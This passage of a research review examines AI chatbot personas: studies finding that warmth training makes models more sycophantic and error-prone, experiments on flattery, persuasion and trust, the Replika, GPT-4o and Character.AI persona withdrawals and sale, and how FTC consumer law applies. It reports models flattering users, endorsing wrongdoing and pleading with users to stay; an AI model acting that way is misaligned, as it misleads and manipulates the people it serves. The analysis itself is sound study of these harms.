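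Further training can damage a model in several ways, so something other than warmth could have caused the errors. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did as well on general knowledge and mathematics. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. So warmth itself seems to be responsible. The researchers suggest that the models learned this from human writing, in which people often soften unwelcome truths to seem kind.

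Asking for warmth in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects, though it lowered one model's score by up to 14 points when users held a false belief. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, steering a model to be more relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic. So three ways of adding warmth have all tended to make models agree more with users.

A company might avoid the problem by training more carefully, for example on the replies of skilled therapists who disagree kindly. Users may also rarely mention their sadness and ask a factual question in the same message. The researchers tested only models, and how many of the extra wrong answers become false beliefs depends on how much users trust the chatbot.

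### Does a humanlike chatbot earn more trust?

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues at Google ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Participants chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for four or five minutes about everyday topics such as food.

In the first experiment, with 1,100 people, 68% rated the chatbot as humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants instead talked about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied. The questionnaire may have drawn out a belief that few would have volunteered.

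The second experiment tested cause and effect with 400 people in each of six countries, independently varying how humanlike the chatbot's design was and how sociable it was. The humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociable version showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style.

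People who got both sets of features rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than people who got neither. They also sent more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), which means the average person with both sets sent more than about 60% of the people with neither. The paper describes this measure inconsistently, however, as a figure caption calls it the length of messages.

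Making the chatbot more humanlike did not change how much people trusted it. In a game with real rewards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the most and least humanlike versions received almost identical amounts (d = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Participants also rated the most humanlike version as no more competent or intelligent than the least humanlike one, which may be why they did not trust it more.

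The overall result may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more engaged and more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the humanlike design without the added sociability made people less inclined to see the chatbot as a friend, say they trusted it, or use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risks of humanlike design depend on culture. That may be true, but each version had only about 100 users per country, and the paper charts 108 comparisons within countries. About five of these would look significant by chance even if the features had no effect anywhere.

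Chatting about food for a few minutes gives people little reason to trust or distrust anyone. The researchers also barred the chatbot from claiming to be human or to have emotions, which excluded much of what makes a persona relationship-seeking. Lending points to a chatbot is also different from believing its advice about a medicine.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to testing belief. They told 407 people about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier and showed them experts' advice to set money aside for the project's risks. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. It was neutral with some people and added greetings, praise and emojis with others. Some people in each group also got explanations tied to their work or hobbies.

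The neutral assistant without tailored explanations was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, but adding both did not. With every version, most people who had approved the experts' budget then rejected it, and the share who did so did not detectably differ between versions. The assistant's arguments seem to have mattered much more than its manner, although the experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant. The warmth it tested was also rather superficial, and praise such as "Great question" may seem insincere in a way that real sympathy would not.

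A persona can influence people even when they trust it less. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Personality as a whole had no effect on donations. The pessimistic chatbots put people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent, yet people tended to give more after talking to them. With about 45 people per personality, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

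*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that a chatbot tuned to shift moral judgments did so, even though the 53 participants did not find it detectably more likeable or convincing than a control chatbot.

### Agreement makes people surer they are right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers on requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three sets of messages (48, 47 and 51). The models sided with the Reddit posters 51% of the time, while the human rate was zero because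 the posts were selected that way.

They then tested how such agreement affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In another, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after endorsement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

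| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects on real conflicts were smaller, but they came from one short chat with a model that endorsed users about as often as commercial products do. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

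People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trains a model on users' approval will therefore tend to make it more flattering, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Tone made no detectable difference to people's judgments, and a warm, humanlike endorsement made them no surer of themselves than a machine-like one did. Making a flattering chatbot sound more like a machine therefore would not solve the problem. Warmth matters here mainly because, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, training a model to be warm also makes it agree with users more.

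The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so they cannot show how much of each difference came from flattery making people more sure and how much from criticism making them less sure. It was also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, as they explain in a 2025 preprint. Some of the people who doubted themselves after criticism may have been right.

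Something similar happens with political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 3,285 people took part in three experiments on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in a control group, and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged people made their views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

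One of the experiments separated the effects of validation and facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but agreeing with people made their views more extreme only when the chatbot supplied facts on their side. This suggests that a chatbot could encourage users without making their views more extreme, provided it gave evidence for both sides. Users may not notice when the evidence is one-sided, since Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

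### Flattering advice that moderated people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided after chatting with an ordinary model, after chatting with one told to be more sycophantic, or without chatting at all.

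The ordinary model was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who forecast the outcome, 82% expected the model to drive people apart. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart.

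A biased adviser can still be informative. Someone who has thought of only five arguments for their plan may become more moderate after hearing those five and three against. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly moderated their views more than others did.

These results conflict less with those on sycophancy and conviction than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people with one that criticised them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with none. The test that found no effect of unmodified GPT-4o on political extremity is closer to the second comparison. The topics also differed. People probably care more about being right in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment exercise, and are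 less likely to know the other side's case.

One experiment suggests that even an unmodified model can affect what users believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Confirming feedback made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule, and a default GPT model had much the same effect. People can discount flattery more easily than they can notice that a chatbot has left out a counterexample.

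Findings also differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred endorsement to criticism. Both could be true if people like about as much agreement as chatbots now provide. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average, and they found no rise in sycophancy over time.

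### Is persona a strong lever on political belief?

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions could be more persuasive than ordinary models because they may know their users intimately and their users are attached to them. Large experiments on political persuasion give this idea little support so far, though none has tested it directly.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much further various changes moved opinion.

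| Change | Extra movement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message from it | +2.94 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Personalising the arguments | +0.43 |

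The researchers personalised the arguments by giving the model details such as the user's initial opinion, reasons for it, age and party. The small effect counts against the idea that knowing the user makes a chatbot much more persuasive, though a companion app may have far more personal information from months of private conversations.

Persuasion depended largely on information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models also used eight styles of argument. Deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judgment and exchanges personal stories, was probably the most like a warm persona. It was less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

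Persona may still have contributed to one result. A version of GPT-4o from 27 March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version from August 2024 that was thought to be the same size. The March version preceded the sycophantic April update and is apparently the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing it. Post-training shapes a model's manner along with much else, so the March version's persona could have helped. But that version also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of persona from the effect of those claims.

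Later work suggests that chatbots can be highly persuasive without a long relationship with the user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) matched AI against elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion. A political campaign trying to change minds would have more reason to invest in arguments than in charm, although charm might keep people listening.

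### Chatbots that sell

Advertising gives companies another reason to influence what users think. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people browsed a catalogue and chose an e-book to keep. Some used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and others used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to choose sponsored books. The researchers recorded which book people chose, whether they preferred it to a dollar in cash, and whether they noticed any bias.

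This design can separate the effect of a prominent position from that of a sales pitch, and the cash offer tests whether people value what the chatbot sold them. But it varies the chatbot's instructions to sell, not its persona. To test whether a warm chatbot sells better than a brisk one, researchers would have to give both the same products and arguments. The charity experiment by Genç and colleagues is the nearest equivalent, and it found no overall effect of personality on donations.

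### Why length of exposure may matter

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, so they might miss effects on trust that may take weeks to develop. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week they saw it much as they saw their own companions. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking persona strengthened participants' belief that AI is conscious, but a single session had no clear effect.

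Longer exposure could also weaken a persona's influence. People in the four-week trial gradually lost some of their enthusiasm for the relationship-seeking chatbot, and regular AI users may learn to discount a chatbot's flattery.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is weaker evidence for the reassuring view than it seems, because its participants encountered very little persuasion. In this field experiment with 3,160 people, some had an assistant that covertly argued for one side on universal basic income. Over the eight weeks, only 44% of those people ever had a conversation in which it did so, and the average was 1.2 such conversations each. By contrast, the single conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were openly about politics, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained a month later.

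Companies are well placed to answer this question. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an experiment on how people used a chatbot made by the company Agnes AI. Using only system prompts, the company randomly gave 9,586 new users either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days. A company could test whether users are more likely to believe a chatbot they have come to like by repeating the experiment with the same factual errors planted in both personas' answers, then correcting the errors afterwards.

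## What happens when a company changes or withdraws a persona?

Few experiments on AI personas last longer than a month, so they reveal little about people who have talked to the same persona for years. Some of the best evidence about those people comes from their reactions when a company changed or withdrew the persona, which show how strong the bond had become. These events also show that the company controls the relationship, because it can alter one side of it overnight with a software update.

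### Replika stops flirting

In early February 2023, Replika companions that had previously flirted with users began rejecting their advances. Luka, the company that makes Replika, had filtered out erotic roleplay without warning users. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, though it is unclear whether the order prompted the filters. Users complained on Reddit that their companions had turned cold, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In a later article, *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, a reporter who covered the change recalled distress among people with serious romantic attachments to their Replikas. In late March, Luka restored the old version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

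*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that the change left users feeling that their companion had become someone else. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Luka had removed only one kind of conversation and kept the companions' names and faces, so users may see what a company regards as a feature as part of who the companion is.

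### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. GPT-4o was the model OpenAI had made too flattering by training it on users' approval. Some of the users who protested felt they had lost a friend, while others had lost a tool they had built their work around. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, a concession to upset users that also gave them a reason to keep paying. He later wrote that withdrawing older models so suddenly had been a mistake, and that OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired GPT-4o.

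On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days may not be "plenty of notice" for someone who has confided in a persona every day for a year. OpenAI argued that it had made its newer models warmer in response to complaints about GPT-5, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm themselves. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

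### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, after several families had sued over harm to their children, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its personas by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit as the date approached. It offered them other features instead, such as Stories, a more structured kind of interactive fiction. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing its steps as in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

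According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general later objected that the change affected only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that teenagers could get around it, and that it did not cover Stories. It was also voluntary, so a future owner could reverse it.

### Character.AI goes up for sale

The question of a future owner became practical when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It still had 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to a US Justice Department filing reported in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns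 over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

For the first month, the only named bidder was Disney, which wanted a licence to some of the company's technology and had no interest in the app, so users might lose every persona on it. On 14 November, Character.AI named an opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the LLC had been formed the day before, and that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

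Smirks and Pangs also won the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, puts the winning bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". Some press reports give only the cash part, $24.7 million. The buyer would get the brand, website, apps and AI models, while Disney would pay $20 million for its licence. As of 5 December, the court had approved neither sale. It plans to hear both on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

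### Who gets the conversations?

The sale also includes adult users' chat histories, which some of Character.AI's personas had promised to keep private. The Justice Department's filing quotes one that called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without the user's permission. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes another, posing as a therapist, that promised testers their words would stay between the two of them. But the Justice Department called the company's actual privacy policy ambiguous, and Bot Mutiny argues that it contained no promise to keep user data out of a sale. Bankruptcy law's main privacy safeguard depends on such a promise. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman has nevertheless been in place since 18 November.

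On 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had warned the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. Several of their demands concerned user data:

- All users should have a chance to delete their data before a sale.
- The buyer should not train models on chats beyond what users, or their parents, had validly agreed to.
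- The buyer should run a proper privacy programme.
- A user who opts out of targeted advertising should have to do so only once, and not separately on each device.

The states also wanted age checks that did not rely on users' word alone, limits on minors' open-ended chats, and safeguards for people in crisis. They wanted an end to characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and to misleading claims about safety or about whether a character is human.

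Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard sale contract Character.AI filed three weeks later included none of these conditions. Under the opening deal with Smirks and Pangs, the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. By then 42 attorneys general were objecting, and they asked the court to exclude some kinds of sensitive data from the sale, along with any models trained on that data.

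The company has since promised, in its December notice, that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. But the states believe that Character.AI recorded many minors as adults, and those accounts would transfer with the rest. The models would transfer too, and Jones points out that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has already learned from them. For adults, the notice includes only the buyer's commitment to maintain existing privacy standards.

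Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale of data and says the chats are moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This is reasonable, since someone attached to a companion may well want its new owner to have their chats. Without them, the companion would have no record of that person. The states' proposal to let people delete their data before the transfer would serve both these users and those who would rather lose the companion than let a new owner have their private chats.

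### What the protests show about dependence

Distress at losing a chatbot is part of what researchers mean by emotional dependence, and some users in these cases almost certainly felt it. Their distress does not show that the chatbot had been bad for them, since people also grieve when a friend moves away or a favourite series ends. Some of the anger also had other causes. Someone who had paid for a year of Replika and then lost the feature they bought it for had reason to be angry even if they did not love their companion.

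Protesters are also a self-selected minority, and their posts cannot show how many others felt the same. The available figures give only rough limits on how many people each change affected.

| Change | Share of users affected | Problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Up to about 1 in 8 (Reuters reported 250,000 paying users out of 2 million) | Includes subscribers who never used erotic roleplay |
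| GPT-4o, 2026 | 0.1% on a given day, according to OpenAI | Only paying users could easily choose it, so the share among them was higher |
| Character.AI, 2025 | About 10% of US accounts (2.1 million of 21.6 million) | Includes abandoned accounts and misses minors who gave a false age |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the 0.1% still choosing GPT-4o may have been several hundred thousand people. Many of them probably just liked how it wrote. The figure also leaves out anyone who had been attached to GPT-4o in August but had since stopped using it.

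The companies' own records probably contain better evidence. When Luka restored the old Replika only to people who had joined before 1 February 2023, it created something close to an experiment. People who joined in the last days of January got the erotic persona back, while otherwise similar people who joined a few days later did not. Comparing how long the two groups stayed and how many hours they spent on the app would help show how that persona affected users. Luka could do this without relying on users' posts about their feelings, though usage records alone would not show whether people were better off.

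### When removing a persona also does harm

When a company discovers that its persona is harming people, withdrawing it can also cause harm. The users most at risk from the persona are often the ones who will suffer most from losing it, and they may also have the fewest other people to turn to.

OpenAI first responded by bringing GPT-4o back. This spared users a sudden loss but kept a model that OpenAI knew to be sycophantic on sale for another six months. Luka's compromise was better in one respect, because it closed the old persona to new users so that nobody else could become attached to it. That is a sensible way to retire a persona that is merely unwise. It would have been a poor choice for Character.AI's minors, because the most attached teenagers would have kept the product that had prompted the company to act.

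Character.AI's falling time limit resembles the way doctors taper a drug. The idea is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of tapering with a sudden stop. Advance notice may cause some distress, since people in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues grew sadder as the end approached, though many of them still took the chance to say goodbye. Notice also gives people time to save their conversations and find support elsewhere, so the case for it is strong despite the possible distress.

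Saving the conversations preserves only part of what people lose. ChatGPT users can download their chats, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, they could continue their old ones with a newer model. But GPT-4o's manner came from its training, and OpenAI did not release the model to users. They can paste old chats into another chatbot and ask it to imitate GPT-4o's manner, but it may not stay in character for long.

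Minors on Character.AI may not get even that. In its December notice, the company does not explain what will happen to the accounts it is leaving out of the sale, or whether their owners can save their characters and chats before it closes.

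## How does existing consumer protection law apply to personas?

The attorneys general who sought conditions on any sale of Character.AI enforce consumer protection laws that are much older than chatbots. The main U.S. federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and most states have their own version. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needs to prove only one. Both can work well against a company that uses false affection to take people's money, but they don't easily fit a persona that merely keeps people talking.

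### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) divides deception into three elements. A company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead, the consumers it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or how they behave towards the product.

Because the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers, the FTC doesn't have to find anyone who was actually misled. It considers the overall impression, so accurate small print or a routine disclaimer may not correct a false headline or message. A notice that a character is artificial therefore might not excuse the character's claim to be a qualified therapist.

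The requirement of reasonableness protects companies from far-fetched complaints. Under the FTC's policy statement, for example, a baker may sell "Danish pastry" that was not made in Denmark. But a false reading can be reasonable even if only a significant minority of people would share it. When a company targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.

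The FTC usually ignores boasts that nobody takes seriously, but it rejected that defence from a company that had called a television aerial an "electronic miracle". It is less clear whether Replika's slogan, "a companion that truly cares", counts as such a boast. Most people know that software doesn't care about them, but care may be the main thing a lonely customer hopes to buy.

Materiality is often the easiest element to prove, because the FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or significantly involves health or safety.

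### The test for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if no one says anything false. The FTC explained in a 1980 letter to two senators that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. According to an FTC account of the period, the agency's broad use of its unfairness power in the 1970s alarmed Congress, which wrote the narrower test into law in 1994.

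Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, though a small harm can qualify if it affects many people. According to the letter, emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", but a footnote leaves open an exception for extreme cases with clear, tangible injury. The footnote compares these cases to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors, which Congress had already banned.

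The second part of the test reflects the FTC's general preference for letting people make their own choices, even poor ones. The agency intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to choosing freely. In one of its examples, a company's workers took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy services. In another, teams of salesmen at the Arthur Murray dance studio put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room without signing a contract. Exploiting people who are especially easy to influence can also be unfair, as when sellers promote fake cures to cancer patients.

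The dance studio is the closest of these to a persona that pleads with users to stay. But an app cannot physically stop users from leaving, and the studio's customers left owing money under a contract.

### Fake admirers

The FTC has brought several cases in which a company or its operators faked human interest in customers to sell subscriptions.

| Case | Tactic | Legal ground for the fake messages | Outcome |
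|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating, 2014 | Invented admirers sent messages that only subscribers could answer | Deception | $616,165 and a duty to disclose virtual profiles |
| Ashley Madison, 2016 | Fake profiles of women encouraged visitors to become paying members | Deception | $8.75 million judgment, mostly suspended, which also covered a data breach |
| NGL, 2024 | Fake anonymous messages came with a paid offer to identify the sender | Deception | $5 million and a ban on offering the app to under-18s |
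| Sendit, 2025 | Much the same as NGL, according to the FTC's allegations | Deception, and unfairness towards children and teenagers | Operators asked the court to dismiss the case in early 2026 |

JDI Dating ran 18 dating websites. The FTC (2014) alleged that people who set up a free profile soon heard from apparent admirers nearby, but had to pay $10 to $30 a month to reply. Nearly all the messages came from software. According to the FTC's business blog, the company called the admirers "Virtual Cupids" and marked their profiles with a tiny "VC" logo, which it explained only in its terms and conditions.

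Staff at Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site, created 24,414 fake female profiles by hand, according to JD Supra's account of the complaint. The FTC (2016) alleged that the company misrepresented messages from these profiles as coming from real women.

NGL and Sendit were apps on which teenagers invited anonymous messages from their friends. The FTC alleged that NGL sent messages of its own, such as "I know what you did", and charged users up to $9.99 a week to find out who sent them. Those who paid received only hints, such as whether the sender had an iPhone, and when users complained, executives called them "suckers".

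The FTC made similar allegations against Sendit in September 2025, and argued that using fake messages to sell subscriptions to children and teenagers was unfair as well as deceptive. Sendit's operators replied that the agency had copied its allegations from the NGL case without facts showing that Sendit had sent such messages, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026).

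Like JDI, a companion app can produce affection automatically, use it to arouse a user's interest, and then charge for the next step. Replika did this with a blurred romantic picture that only subscribers could open. But users of companion apps know that the character is artificial, whereas JDI's customers believed that a person had written to them, and Inside Privacy notes that Ashley Madison's users had no way to tell real profiles from fake ones.

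This difference matters under the deception test. The JDI settlement allowed virtual admirers as long as the company disclosed them clearly. A companion app that calls itself an AI has already made that disclosure, so the FTC would have to show that the persona misled people about something else, such as whether it keeps users' secrets, has professional qualifications or feels anything.

The precedents apply more directly if a persona says it is human. They also apply to a company that passes off automated messages as coming from other users. The unfairness argument against Sendit may be more useful for ordinary companion apps, because unfairness doesn't depend on a false belief. However, the injury in that case was still an unwanted purchase.

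### Designs that make refusal difficult

The FTC has also acted against interfaces that steer people without using fake admirers. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over allegations that it had charged players for unintended purchases. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons let players incur a charge with one press, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and that Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies. The agency called the unauthorised charges unfair. Its order requires Epic to get customers' express consent before charging them.

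In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to leave. The agency alleged that customers had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel online. Amazon staff had named this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

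The Amazon case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that requires online sellers to disclose the terms of recurring charges, get consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The law could apply to some personas. When customers asked JDI to stop charging them, the company sometimes asked why they wanted to cancel. A companion that begged subscribers to reconsider when they tried to cancel would obstruct them in the same way, but more forcefully.

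The comparison with the Epic and Amazon cases fails when the user wants to end a conversation rather than a subscription. Those companies' customers lost money, and the FTC could calculate refunds from billing records. Someone who stays up late talking to a free chatbot has lost no money and has typed each message deliberately. The FTC would first have to establish that lost time or growing dependence is an injury the law recognises.

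### Trusted characters that sell to children

American broadcasting rules deal with affection for a character more directly. Since the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission has restricted "host-selling", in which a character from a children's programme appears in advertisements during or next to that programme. The policy reflects a concern that young children trust these characters and struggle to tell the programme from the advertising. It covers programmes for children aged 12 and under.

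The FTC acted on a similar concern in the 1970s, when Hudson Pharmaceutical used Spider-Man to advertise vitamins to children. The agency thought children might trust the hero enough to take too many. Under a consent order, Hudson agreed to stop using him in advertising aimed at children.

Unlike a television host, an AI persona can talk to one child at a time, learn what the child likes and answer the child's objections. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes allegations that some Character.AI chatbots imitated characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street. If such a chatbot recommended a toy or a paid upgrade, the reason for the host-selling policy would apply more strongly than it does to a cartoon character in a 30-second advertisement.

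The policy would not apply to chatbots because it covers television. It also concerns advertising, so it does not address a character that asks a child only to keep chatting. It is mainly useful as a model for new rules. A regulator can enforce it by checking which character appeared in which advertisement, without proving that any child was misled or harmed. Adults have no equivalent protection, and a company could reasonably object to one, since adults are expected to recognise a sales pitch from a character they like.

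### One farewell under both tests

Suppose a companion app's chatbot answers a user's goodbye with "I exist solely for you", part of the plea for attention that De Freitas and colleagues tested in their farewell experiments. The user is an adult on a free plan who knows the chatbot is software.

Taken literally, the line is false, because the company runs the chatbot to make money and the same model talks to many other people. But it would be difficult to prove deception, which requires showing that the line would mislead a reasonable user. The company could argue that everyone understands it as dialogue, much as people understand a valentine's promise of eternal love.

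In reply, the FTC could cite the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking personas slightly strengthened people's belief that AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings, though most remained unconvinced. But that result is an average shift, and the FTC would need to know how many users the particular line misled. The best evidence would be a survey asking the app's users what they took the line to mean. If the app was aimed at children or people in mental distress, the FTC could survey that group, and the result might be very different.

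Materiality would be easier to establish. In the experiments, people stayed longer after the plea than after a neutral goodbye. But this doesn't show they stayed because they believed the claim, since some may just have been responding to a dramatic remark. The FTC could instead rely on its presumption that express claims are material. The rationale for that presumption is that businesses make claims they expect consumers to care about, which is less convincing when a model generated the line and nobody at the company chose it.

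An unfairness case would avoid the argument about belief. The company would struggle to identify a large benefit from the plea, because enjoyment did not explain why people in the experiments stayed. Its better argument would be that users can avoid any harm by closing the app. The FTC could answer that the plea obstructs free choice, as the salesmen at Arthur Murray did, but the plea is a much smaller obstacle.

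Substantial injury is the hardest element to prove. The plea kept people an average of 26 seconds longer. Even if it had the same effect every night for a year, a user would lose only about two and a half hours. The FTC can add up small harms across many users, but its letter doesn't mention lost time as an injury and discourages cases based on emotional harm alone.

A few changes to the facts would make the case much stronger. If the chatbot followed the line with an offer of unlimited messages for $20, the injury would be financial. If the company knew that the user was suicidal and losing sleep, the injury would be a risk to health. If the company's own tests had shown that pleas increase distress in heavy users, the FTC would have evidence of harm that outsiders could not easily collect.

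### What the FTC has done about chatbots

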